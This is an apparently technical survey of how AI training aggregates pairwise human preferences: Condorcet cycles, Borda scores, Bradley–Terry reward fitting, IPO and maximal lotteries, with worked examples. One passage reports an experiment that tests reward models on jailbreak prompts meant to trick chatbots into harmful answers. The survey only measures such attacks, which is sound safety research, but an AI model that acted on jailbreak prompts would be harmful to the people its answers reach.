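Much of the evidence comes from web search. Microsoft's MSLR data contain experts' judgements of how relevant documents are to search queries. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* treats each of 136 features of these documents, such as PageRank, as a simple search engine, and estimates the winning probability for each pair of engines from 400,000 simulated comparisons. Each comparison merges the two engines' results into one list, and a simulated user's clicks decide which engine wins. Under two standard models of clicking, one engine beats all the others. No engine does so under a third model, in which the user keeps reading after finding a good document in order to learn about several sides of a topic.

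The same work then drew 10,000 random subsets of each size under this third model. The share with a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the subsets grew, and *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) found the same decline. Jamieson and colleagues also found no Condorcet winner in their version of the data. Some sets come close to having one. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) reports a set of 16 engines in which three each beat 14 of the other 15. Each of the three loses only once, and the three contests among them produce three losses, so they must beat one another in a circle.

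In about 51% of the sampled matrices, a Borda winner was among the engines that beat the most opponents. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only engine in that group. But the 51% figure includes matrices with and without a Condorcet winner, so it is not the rate at which the Borda and Condorcet winners agree. The users were also simulated, and whether a Condorcet winner exists depends on how users click, so these results are only indirect evidence about people.

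Liu and colleagues approach the question mathematically. They assume that each of m labelers has a strict ranking of all n responses and draws it independently from a Luce model. In this model every response has a positive weight. The labeler picks the top response with probability proportional to the weights, picks the second from the remaining responses in the same way, and continues to the end. All weights lie between two fixed positive bounds. One response beats another if a majority of the m labelers prefer it. With three or more labelers, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is then at least

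1 − c₁·e^(−c₂·n),

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of labelers and the bounds on the weights, but not on n.

Cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three equally weighted labelers, for example, any given triple of responses forms a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, and the chance that none of them is a cycle is (17/18)^10, about 0.56. With 300 responses and 100 separate triples, it is about 0.003. The true chance of avoiding cycles is even smaller, because the responses also form many other triples.

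This result is about majorities within a panel, not within the population from which the labelers are drawn. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeler prefers one response to another with probability equal to the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so in the population a reward exists even in the strong sense and there are no cycles. If the panel only stands in for a larger public, its cycles are sampling noise that appears because it has few labelers. But if the panel is itself the group whose wishes count, the theorem shows that a reward will almost certainly misrepresent some of its majorities.

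The theorem also doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner, since a single cycle among poor responses is enough to satisfy it. Liu and colleagues prove separately that, under the same assumptions, the probability of a Condorcet winner with n responses and m labelers shrinks like n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three labelers this is 1/√n, so a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about ten times less likely. For an even number of labelers it is 1/n. The probability still goes to zero if a minority of the labelers have arbitrary rankings.

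These results apply to very long lists. The decline begins only when the number of responses is very large compared with the ratio of the weights. If one response has a weight of 1,000 and nine others have a weight of 1, each labeler has a 99% chance of ranking the heavy response first, so it is almost certain to be a Condorcet winner. Cycles are also much less common in short lists. When Liu and colleagues drew random divisions of the labelers among the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% produced a cycle.

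Recent data from human annotators suggest that purely random rankings overstate how often cycles occur. *TASTE* (2026) is a data set in which designers judge AI-generated graphic designs. Random rankings would have produced a cycle in 21.1% of cases. The observed rate was at or below this level on all nine criteria, with 80 items each, and significantly below it on four. A population split into opposing factions would have pushed the rate above 21.1%. The results fit a weak shared order with individual noise, although the samples for the other five criteria are too small to rule out random rankings.

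Showing that preferences are transitive takes more than failing to find a violation, because a small data set may be too noisy to reveal one. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore starts from the assumption that weak transitivity fails, and accepts transitivity only if the data contradict every possible violation. For each triple of options, the test measures the evidence against a cycle in each direction. It accepts transitivity at the 5% level if the smallest of these values exceeds 4.23. For example, suppose three options have a consistent order and the better one in each pair wins exactly 60% of the comparisons. The smallest value is then 4.03 with 100 comparisons per pair, which is too low to accept transitivity, and 4.43 with 110, which is high enough.

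The threshold stays the same for any number of options, but longer lists need more data because one close triple can prevent a positive result. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, and Toyoda has tried it only on simulated data. Since the test doesn't cover strong transitivity, a positive result is evidence that a top option exists, possibly tied, but not that it is also the Borda winner.

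### Finding a Condorcet winner

A learner that wrongly assumes a Condorcet winner exists may never settle on one option. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* reports that the regret of such a learner grew in proportion to the number of rounds on a search problem with five engines and no Condorcet winner.

If a Condorcet winner does exist, the learner can identify it in two ways. It can show that the winner beats everyone, or it can show that every other action loses to someone. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how many comparisons this takes. Detecting a margin Δ takes about 1/Δ² comparisons, because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of their number. For many actions and a fixed probability of error, the total is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of two sums over all actions i other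 than the winner c:

Σ 1/(p(c, i) − 1/2)² and Σ K/L(i).

L(i) is the sum of the squared margins of all of i's defeats. The first sum accounts for the comparisons needed to check the winner's own contests, and the second for those needed to find a defeat for every other action. The second sum contains the factor K because the learner doesn't know in advance which of the K actions beat i.

In the T-shirt example, all nine of c's margins are 0.01, so the first sum is 9/0.01² = 90,000. The second sum is larger because b loses only to c, by 0.01, and contributes 10/0.01² = 100,000 on its own. The other eight options lose heavily to b and are easy to eliminate.

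The second approach helps when the other actions beat one another decisively. Suppose c beats each of 99 other actions with probability 0.51, and each of those 99 loses to 49 of the others with probability 0.9. The first sum is 990,000, while the second is about 1,300. Earlier guarantees either depended on the first sum or, for problems with many actions, included a term that grew with the square of the number of actions.

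The method of Saad and colleagues eliminates actions in rounds and doesn't need to know the margins in advance. In each round, it takes each remaining action and searches the full list for an opponent that clearly beats it. It combines the result with a measure of how the action does in its harder contests against the other remaining actions, then drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If the learner must be very sure of the answer, a longer search for each action's strongest opponent is worthwhile, because a larger margin takes fewer comparisons to confirm. In simulations with 100 to 900 actions, the method needed fewer comparisons than two earlier ones.

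Saad and colleagues also prove that no reliable method can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors. For any matrix without ties, they can rearrange the entries so that the informative defeats are as hard to find as the formula implies. Under strong stochastic transitivity, every other action loses by the most to the Condorcet winner, so searching for other opponents doesn't help and the first sum is the best possible.

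## How does maximising a Borda score differ from maximising a reward?

As noted earlier, if preferences follow a reward r and a strictly increasing link function ρ, the action with the highest reward also has the highest Borda score, whatever the opponents. To prove this, fix a context x and an opponent distribution μ, and write each win probability in terms of rewards:

B_μ(x, a) = the average of ρ(r(x, a) − r(x, a')) over opponents a' drawn from μ.

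The right-hand side depends on the action a only through its reward, so B_μ(x, a) = g(r(x, a)), where g(t) is the average of ρ(t − r(x, a')) over the same opponents. Raising t raises every term in the average, so g is strictly increasing. A higher reward therefore means a higher Borda score, equal rewards mean equal scores, and the same actions maximise both. The proof also works for a continuum of actions.

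The link function has to be strictly increasing. Suppose people can't notice a reward difference smaller than 1, so ρ equals 1/2 for all such differences. If the only two actions have rewards 0 and 0.5, both score 1/2. A flat stretch can create a tie but can't reverse an order, so the action with the highest reward is still a Borda winner, though perhaps not the only one. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) allows link functions with flat stretches. It recommends ranking by Borda score instead of by the fitted rewards, because actions with different rewards may not differ in their comparison results.

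### Mixtures and averages over prompts

The two objectives can rank mixtures of actions differently because g is nonlinear. For example, three actions called low, middle and high could have Bradley–Terry rewards of 0, 2 and 10, with opponents drawn uniformly from all three.

| Policy | Expected reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 0 | 0.21 |
| Always middle | 2 | 0.46 |
| Always high | 10 | 0.83 |
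| Low 70% of the time, high 30% | 3 | 0.39 |

The mixture has a higher expected reward than the middle action but a lower Borda score, and it loses to the middle action 62% of the time. The increase in reward from 2 to 10 is four times the increase from 0 to 2, but it adds only one and a half times as much to the Borda score, because an action that already wins nearly every comparison can't win many more. Expected reward and Borda score rank the two options differently for any mixture of the low and high actions with between 20% and 41% of the high action.

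This hardly matters for a single prompt, since both objectives prefer the high action to any mixture, but it matters when we average over prompts. Suppose two language models answer the same ten prompts, each with a low, a middle and a high answer. Model X always gives the middle answer, while model Y gives the high answer to three prompts and the low answer to the other seven. Y has the higher average reward and X the higher average Borda score, by the same arithmetic as in the table. A model that could give the best answer to every prompt would be optimal under both objectives. Real models can't, so training has to trade off some prompts against others, and the objective affects how.

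The same thing happens when the scores are measured directly rather than estimated from comparisons. Suppose one robot-control policy succeeds completely 70% of the time and otherwise scores zero, while another always earns a partial score of 0.85. The first has the lower mean but wins whenever it succeeds, so a Bradley–Terry ranking places it first, however many comparisons there are. This may also occur in real trials that *AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking such policies, takes from RoboArena, a public collection of robot evaluations. Two policies there have mean scores of 0.43, ahead of two others with 0.42 and 0.40, but their Bradley–Terry scores are lower (0.18 and 0.20, against 0.28 and 0.26). The margins of error on those scores are about 0.13, though, so the difference could easily be chance.

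Expected reward and Borda score belong to one family of scores for a policy against fixed opponents. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) set two requirements for such a score to respect the comparison data. When there is only one prompt, one answer and one opponent, the score must rise with the win probability. It must also weight prompts, answers and opponents by how often they occur. The only scores that meet both requirements are averages of h(win probability), where h is strictly increasing. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the average Borda score. If h is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, it is the average reward, up to a constant. Under Bradley–Terry, if the policy is unrestricted, all scores in the family have the same optimal policy, whatever the opponents.

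Without independent evidence about how large the benefits are, the average Borda score seems safer to maximise than the average reward, because no single prompt can dominate it. If the rewards are real amounts of benefit, the Borda score ignores some of that benefit, but comparisons are a poor way to measure large rewards. In the table's example, the high action loses to the middle one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and to the low one about once in 22,000. A few hundred comparisons would probably show no losses, and would fit a reward of 10 about as well as a reward of 100. On the log-odds scale, a rise in win probability from 99.91% to 99.97% also adds one unit of reward, the same as a rise from 50% to 73%.

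### Fitting a reward that does not exist

Most systems that learn from comparisons fit a Bradley–Terry reward without checking whether one exists. Under some conditions, the fitted reward ranks the options by Borda score.

Suppose we compare every pair of K actions n times, where n is very large, and choose the rewards that make the results most probable. Action i wins a share p(i, j) of its comparisons with j. Writing σ for the logistic function, the log-likelihood is

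L(r) = n · Σ [p(i, j)·log σ(r(i) − r(j)) + p(j, i)·log σ(r(j) − r(i))], summed over all pairs.

The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so the derivative of L with respect to r(i) simplifies to

n · Σ [p(i, j) − σ(r(i) − r(j))], summed over all j other than i.

At the maximum this is zero for every action, so each action's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Now add 1/2 to both totals for the comparison of i with itself, and divide by K:

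B(i) = (1/K) · Σ σ(r(i) − r(j)), summed over all j.

The right-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of r(i) for every action, so the fitted rewards rank the actions exactly as their Borda scores do. This holds whether or not the probabilities p(i, j) came from a reward.

*Distributional Preference Learning* proved this for preference learning in which the comparisons depend on something hidden from the model, such as who gave the answer. The mathematics is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for B(i) to Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, though Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true.

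In the running example, the fitted rewards are about 0.42 for a, 0 for c and −0.42 for b.

| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| a beats c | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| c beats b | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The fit gets the totals right and so reproduces a's average against b and c exactly ((0.70 + 0.60)/2 = 0.65), but it gets the winner wrong in two of the three pairs. Every ranking of a cycle gets at least one pair wrong, but c > a > b would get only one wrong, so the fit doesn't minimise the number of reversed results.

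The error comes from fitting all the pairs together. With only the comparisons between a and c, the fitted reward difference would be log(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, and c would correctly rank above a. Adding b, which ranks below both in the final fit, reverses their order. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes this contrast between fitting one pair and fitting many, and constructs smooth training losses that approximate other voting rules. These include the Copeland rule, which counts how many opponents an action beats and ignores the margins, and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgements.

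Developers can also apply the Copeland rule unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting a reward. The fitted reward then ranks actions by how many others they beat. In the running example each action beats exactly one other, so all three would get the same reward, and a's 90% record against b would count the same as a 51% record.

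### When the fit stops following Borda scores

The derivation needs even sampling, unlimited data and a model that can give each action its own reward.

Whether all pairs are compared equally often makes the biggest difference here. Suppose that, in the running example, a and c are compared w times as often as each of the other two pairs. If w is above 2.5, the fitted reward ranks c first. At w = 9, the fitted rewards are 0 for c, −0.28 for a and −0.76 for b. People's preferences and the uniform Borda scores stay the same as w changes. This is why Hays and colleagues warn that the equivalence may fail if some pairs are compared more often than others.

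Halpern and colleagues' proof allows some uneven sampling. It assumes that both members of each pair come independently from a distribution μ, which need not be uniform. The fitted rewards then follow the Borda scores with μ as the opponent distribution. A company that samples two answers from its current model therefore gets Borda scores against that model's typical answers. If the company then discards pairs it finds uninformative, or collects extra comparisons of the leading answers, the guarantee no longer applies.

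Limited data is a milder problem, provided that every pair gets the same number of comparisons. Hays and colleagues show that the fitted ranking then matches the Borda scores calculated from the observed votes, so the only error is sampling noise. An action that wins all its comparisons would get an infinite reward, but a small penalty on squared rewards prevents this. The penalty adds a multiple of r(i) to the right-hand side of the equation, which remains strictly increasing, so the ranking doesn't change. For language models, however, equal numbers of comparisons are unrealistic, because most possible pairs of answers are never compared.

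The last condition fails whenever a model has to generalise, since changing one answer's reward then changes the rewards of others. Suppose a reward model can only multiply an answer's length by some number, and every annotator ranks a 1,100-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer third. The best fit gives longer answers higher rewards, because this gets two of the three pairs right by wide margins. It therefore ranks the 200-word answer above the 100-word answer, although every annotator prefers the shorter one. The Borda score never reverses a unanimous preference in this way, since an option that everybody prefers to another does at least as well against every opponent. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) showing that the same failure can occur for a broad class of training losses when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features,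 and report that later work extends it to richer models. A large neural network is far more flexible than a rule about length, but no result guarantees that it follows the Borda order on answers it has never seen compared.

### When people disagree

If a fitted reward is a Borda score, training on many people's judgements amounts to holding a Borda election among them. Whether this is a good way to settle their disagreements depends on the case.

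Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people choose a colour. Two of them rank red > green > blue, and three rank blue > red > green. Red wins with 7 pairwise votes, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although three of the five people put blue first. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Including green therefore changes the winner from blue to red, even though green cannot win because everyone prefers red to it.

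The Borda score is usually defended on the grounds that it favours options with broad support. Everyone in the example ranks red first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. A public assistant that gives everybody an acceptable answer may be better than one that delights 60% of its users and annoys the rest. Halpern and colleagues present this as the main argument for Borda. They also present the classic objection that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

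The strength of this defence here depends on green. Red does 0.4 better than blue against green, and 0.1 worse against either red or blue, so red has the higher score only if green makes up more than a fifth of the opponents. If green is a serious alternative, the fact that two people prefer it to blue is informative. If somebody added green to make red look good, the case for red is as weak as the case for candidate B after B2 joins Borda's election. The three people who like blue could also retaliate by reporting blue > green > red. Blue would then win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red. *Distributional Preference Learning* warns that annotators who understand the system have an incentive to misreport in this way.

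Broad support doesn't always win under the Borda rule either. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that must apply one strategy to three prompts because it can't tell them apart. The prompts play the part of voters. Strategy A gets 4 Borda points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, but C has the highest total utility. One set of utilities that fits the example is this:

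| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

C is the compromise strategy and ranks second on every prompt, but it loses to A, which fails completely on one of them. A beats C by 0.1 on two prompts and loses by 0.5 on the third, but the comparisons record only two wins and one loss. Switching to majority rule would not help, because A is also the Condorcet winner.

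No other method of processing the comparisons can reliably solve this. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any training method that uses only comparisons, even unlimited and noiseless ones, there is some set of utilities for which the resulting model falls short of the best possible one by a factor of order √m, where m is the number of strategies available to the model. For example, the comparisons in the table would be the same if C's utilities were 0.1 on every prompt, but A would then be the best choice.

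*Distributional Preference Learning* gives a more practical example, in which a company trains an admissions assistant for school students on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 1.2 units, but an answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons with one that omits it.

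The same work shows that the fitted order does match average utility if each person's utility for an option is the option's average plus an independent random deviation, drawn from the same distribution for every option. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. In the Pell Grant example, the deviations don't follow the same distribution, because one answer divides people much more than the other.

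An experiment in the paper shows how large the effect can be. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, option a has utility a. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is 2a or 0, depending on a coin toss the learner never sees. Average utility therefore equals a everywhere and is highest at 1. But an option just below 0.8 beats a random alternative about 90% of the time, and option 1 only about 55% of the time. The rewards fitted to the comparisons closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

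The unseen factor can also be the standard by which annotators judge. The researchers trained reward models on a set of chatbot comparisons in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher on 4% of these prompts, the one trained only on helpfulness on 52%, and the one trained on both on 25%. Training on the combined data had averaged two standards that should not have been treated as interchangeable. A model that estimated a range of rewards for each answer, and scored answers by the bottom of that range, reduced the 25% rate to 13%, but was two percentage points less accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

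Underweighting strong preferences can also be an advantage. A rule that adds up intensities gives the most power to whoever feels, or claims to feel, most strongly, and *Distributional Preference Learning* notes that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues bound how badly the Borda winner can do when people's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with steepness η, which measures how strongly a difference in reward affects a choice. In the worst case, the highest achievable average reward exceeds the Borda winner's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². When η is large, no rule based on one comparison per person can guarantee a factor below about η/2, which a maximal lottery achieves. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can reveal more about how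 opinion divides, which may help more than changing how the same votes are counted.

### Maximising the win probability directly

If a fitted reward is only an indirect way to get a Borda ranking, a learner could skip the reward and maximise the probability of winning. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for language models. When it was first released in 2023, two methods dominated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a Bradley–Terry reward and then trains the model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum but trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

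Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues put both into a general objective. For a given prompt, it is

the average of Ψ(f(x, a, a')) − τ · KL(π, π_ref),

where a comes from the policy π being trained, a' comes from a fixed policy μ, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the first term is the policy's Borda score with μ as the opponent distribution. The researchers called this second choice identity preference optimisation, or IPO.

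The optimal IPO policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(a) · exp(B_μ(a)/τ).

In the running example, with a uniform reference policy, uniform opponents and τ = 0.1, the policy chooses a 67% of the time, c 24% and b 9%. Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty can always limit how far the policy moves from the reference.

If the objective uses log-odds and the first of two answers wins every comparison, its log-odds are infinite and the optimal policy never gives the second answer, however large the regularisation strength τ is. Under IPO the two answers score 0.75 and 0.25, and with τ = 1 the policy still gives the second answer 38% of the time. Small data sets often make an answer look certain to win, since one that wins 80% of the time has a 51% chance of winning three comparisons out of three. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from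 this than DPO because, in practice, developers stop the reward model from fitting the data perfectly.

IPO also doesn't need to estimate Borda scores. For each recorded comparison between a winner w and a loser l, it takes the increase in the log-probability of w during training, subtracts the increase for l, and penalises the squared difference between this gap and 1/(2τ). A policy can't reach the target on every pair, because the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. If both answers in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the policy that minimises the average penalty has a gap between any two answers equal to the difference in their Borda scores divided by τ. Least squares therefore reduces inconsistent comparisons to Borda scores, as the Bradley–Terry fit does, but keeps the gaps bounded.

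An answer's score still depends on the choice of opponents. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO with the reference policy as the opponent, so an answer's score is its probability of beating what the model would have written before training. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that no fixed opponent distribution makes IPO favour the Condorcet winner in every problem that has one. For any number of answers above two, they also construct preferences with a consistent order in which a suitable choice of opponents can put the best answer in any position except last. A distribution chosen for the particular problem can favour the Condorcet winner. If nearly all the opponents are copies of the winner, it scores about 1/2 and every other answer scores less, but choosing such a distribution requires some idea of which answer is the winner.

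Under strong stochastic transitivity, the choice of opponents cannot reverse the Borda ranking, but it still affects how concentrated the policy becomes. Chen and colleagues prove that, under an additional condition on the preferences, drawing more opponents from the top of the ranking widens the gaps between the Borda scores of good answers. The policy then distinguishes better between good answers but produces less variety.

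Many developers now collect new comparisons from the model as it improves, so the opponents change during training. In the running example, c has the highest score if nearly all opponents are a, b has the highest if they are c, and a has the highest if they are b. A policy that keeps adapting to its own latest answers can therefore cycle through all three. Chen and colleagues prove that such oscillations can occur when the updates are too aggressive, and that strongly transitive preferences can drive the policy towards a single answer. They also find settings that guarantee convergence. Training against a changing opponent does not, in general, produce a Borda winner. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the online version of IPO is equivalent to a method for finding the equilibrium of a game between two policies.

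Zhang and Ranganath point out that IPO's loss can also improve during training while the win rate falls, because a model can handle the recorded pairs better and still shift probability towards bad answers that the data don't contain. Generating new answers throughout training and scoring their win probability avoids this mismatch, but it requires reinforcement learning, which is harder to run successfully.

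Zhang and Ranganath tested how much the choice of objective matters in practice by training Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, on two public data sets. They replaced the human labels with those of a trained judge model so that they knew the exact preference probabilities. They then maximised the win probability against the original model, its logarithm or its log-odds, with four penalty strengths and three ways of estimating preferences, which made 72 combinations across the two data sets. On one data set, with the exact probabilities and the three weaker penalties, maximising the win probability gave win rates of 65% to 68%, while maximising the log-odds gave 42% to 55%. The advantage disappeared when a fitted Bradley–Terry reward replaced the exact probabilities, with win rates of 65% to 70% for the win probability and 64% to 70% for the log-odds. No objective was consistently best across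 the 72 combinations, and access to the exact probabilities didn't reliably help. How far training reduced its loss predicted the final win rate better than the objective, the penalty strength or the way of estimating preferences did.

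## What else can be optimised when preferences are cyclic?

In the running example, the Borda winner a loses to c 60% of the time. Other objectives reflect the individual contests more closely, but they have drawbacks.

### Counting victories

The Copeland rule ranks actions by their Copeland score, the number of opponents each one beats. It is attractive mainly because it always selects a Condorcet winner if one exists, and because an action can't make up for a defeat by beating a weak opponent by a large margin.

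Ignoring margins makes ties common, as in the running example, and means that small errors can change the result. If c beat a with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, all three actions would still tie. At 0.49, a would beat both other actions and win outright, while c would beat neither. The change from 0.51 to 0.49 would alter a's Borda score by less than 0.01. If the true probability were 0.51, a learner that compared a and c 1,000 times would see the wrong majority about a quarter of the time.

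Copeland scores also depend on clones, as *Contextual Dueling Bandits* points out. In the running example, copying an action makes whichever action beats it the Copeland winner. Adding a second copy of b gives action a two victories, while every other action still has one.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) describes reward-based training as a search for a Copeland winner. But its formula adds up margins, which gives the Borda winner when people's preferences are a matter of degree.

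### A lottery that no action beats

If every single action loses to something, the learner can still choose at random. A maximal lottery gives each action i a probability w(i) such that, for every opponent j,

Σ w(i)·p(i, j) ≥ 1/2, summed over all i.

We can picture this as a game in which two players each pick an action in secret, and each player's payoff is the probability that their action is preferred. The players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, so neither can guarantee more than 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each can guarantee 1/2 by choosing the right mixture of actions. A maximal lottery therefore always exists, and *Contextual Dueling Bandits* named it the von Neumann winner for this reason.

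In the running example, let the lottery play a, b and c with probabilities x, y and z. All three must be positive. If the lottery used only two actions, the weaker of the two would only drag it down, and a lottery on one action loses to whatever beats that action. The lottery must also tie exactly with each action it uses. It wins half the time against itself and at least half the time against each of its members, so it can't win more than half against any of them. This gives three equations, in which each number is a win probability minus one half:

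- Against a, action b is 0.4 below one half and c is 0.1 above it, so 0.4y = 0.1z.
- Against b, action a is 0.4 above and c is 0.1 below, so 0.4x = 0.1z.
- Against c, action a is 0.1 below and b is 0.1 above, so x = y.

Therefore z is four times x and four times y, and the lottery plays a with probability 1/6, b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 2/3. We can check its chance of winning against each opponent:

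- Against a: 1/6 · 0.5 + 1/6 · 0.1 + 2/3 · 0.6 = 0.5.
- Against b: 1/6 · 0.9 + 1/6 · 0.5 + 2/3 · 0.4 = 0.5.
- Against c: 1/6 · 0.4 + 1/6 · 0.6 + 2/3 · 0.5 = 0.5.

An action's weight can fall when its win rate rises. In a cycle of three, each action's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so c gets the most weight because a beats b by the largest margin. If a beat b only 60% of the time, each action would get 1/3. Raising a's win rate against b from 60% to 90% therefore halves a's weight. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, list maximal lotteries as violating monotonicity, the requirement that an improvement in an action's ranking never lowers its probability.

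The weights also depend on the payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study games that pay some function of the win probability instead of the probability itself. In the running example, three such payoffs give these lotteries:

| Payoff | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for beating the opponent, −1 for losing to it | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
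| Win probability | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Log-odds of winning | 13.5% | 13.5% | 73.0% |

Shi and colleagues prove that the game selects the Condorcet winner, whenever one exists, if and only if every win probability below one half has a lower payoff than a tie and every one above one half has at least the payoff of a tie. If the payoffs are also symmetric around a tie, the lottery uses only actions from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Majorities therefore determine which actions are eligible, with the payoffs setting how often each appears. Deciding how much margins should count is a value judgement, much like choosing the opponent distribution for a Borda score.

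### Regret against the strongest challenger

Under the Borda objective, the regret of an action is how far its average win rate falls below the Borda winner's. A maximal lottery has no single best action to compare with, so regret is measured by the policy's exploitability, which is the highest win probability any opponent achieves against it, minus one half. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use win probability minus loss probability, which doubles the value.

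| Policy | Borda score | Shortfall in average wins | Strongest challenger | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.60 | 0 | c, wins 60% | 0.10 |
| Always b | 0.40 | 0.20 | a, wins 90% | 0.40 |
| Always c | 0.50 | 0.10 | b, wins 60% | 0.10 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.50 | 0.10 | none | 0 |

The lottery's average win rate is 0.10 lower than a's, but it avoids a's 60% chance of losing to c. This is a good trade if an opponent can respond to the policy, as a competitor can when it sees a company's product. It is harder to justify if opponents are drawn at random from a known pool, because then a wins more often.

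*Contextual Dueling Bandits* defines cumulative regret as the total margin of the single challenger that would have done best against the learner's choices over the whole run. Suppose a learner plays a against itself once, b against itself once and c against itself four times. Any fixed challenger would win exactly three of these six rounds on average, so the regret is zero, even though in each round some action would have had at least a 60% chance of winning. The Borda regret for the same rounds is 0.2 for b plus 4 · 0.1 for c, or 0.6 in total.

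This definition also fixes the earlier problem in which a learner that always played c appeared to do better than the optimum. The strongest challenger to c is b, so that learner's regret is now 0.1 per round. Total regret is never negative, because the maximal lottery does at least as well as anything the learner plays, and so at least one of its members does too.

### Finding the lottery by playing

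Swamy and colleagues prove that one learner can find the lottery by training against itself, because the game is the same for both players. Two learners could also find it by training against each other, but this is often unstable and requires two models. The single-learner method samples several behaviours from the current policy, compares them, and rewards each with its win rate against the others. This reward is a Borda score whose opponents are drawn from the policy itself, so it changes as the policy learns.

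A policy that adapts to its own answers can keep cycling through the three actions of the running example, but its average over time approaches the lottery. This holds for any learning rule whose average regret goes to zero, and the average policy's exploitability shrinks at the same rate as the average regret.

Keeping every past version of a large language model to compute such an average would take a lot of storage. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore add a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium without averaging, and that its KL divergence from the equilibrium falls in proportion to one over the number of steps.

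In the running example, adding a penalty of strength 0.1 with a uniform reference changes the equilibrium probabilities to 39% for a, 13% for b and 48% for c. With the same penalty, the Borda objective gave a probability of 67% for a. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the penalised solution as a quantal response equilibrium, an older concept from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best one.

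Munos and colleagues see another advantage in learning a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts which one people prefer. Unlike a fitted reward, the probability that a beats c does not depend on which pairs people compared, so uneven sampling leaves the lottery unchanged. The advantage shrinks when data is limited, because the model may be wrong about pairs that people rarely compared.

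### Majorities, near-ties and groups

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always plays it. Liu and colleagues prove that, when there are no exact ties, the lottery otherwise mixes several actions. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, maximal lotteries are the only rule for choosing mixtures that satisfies probabilistic versions of those conditions.

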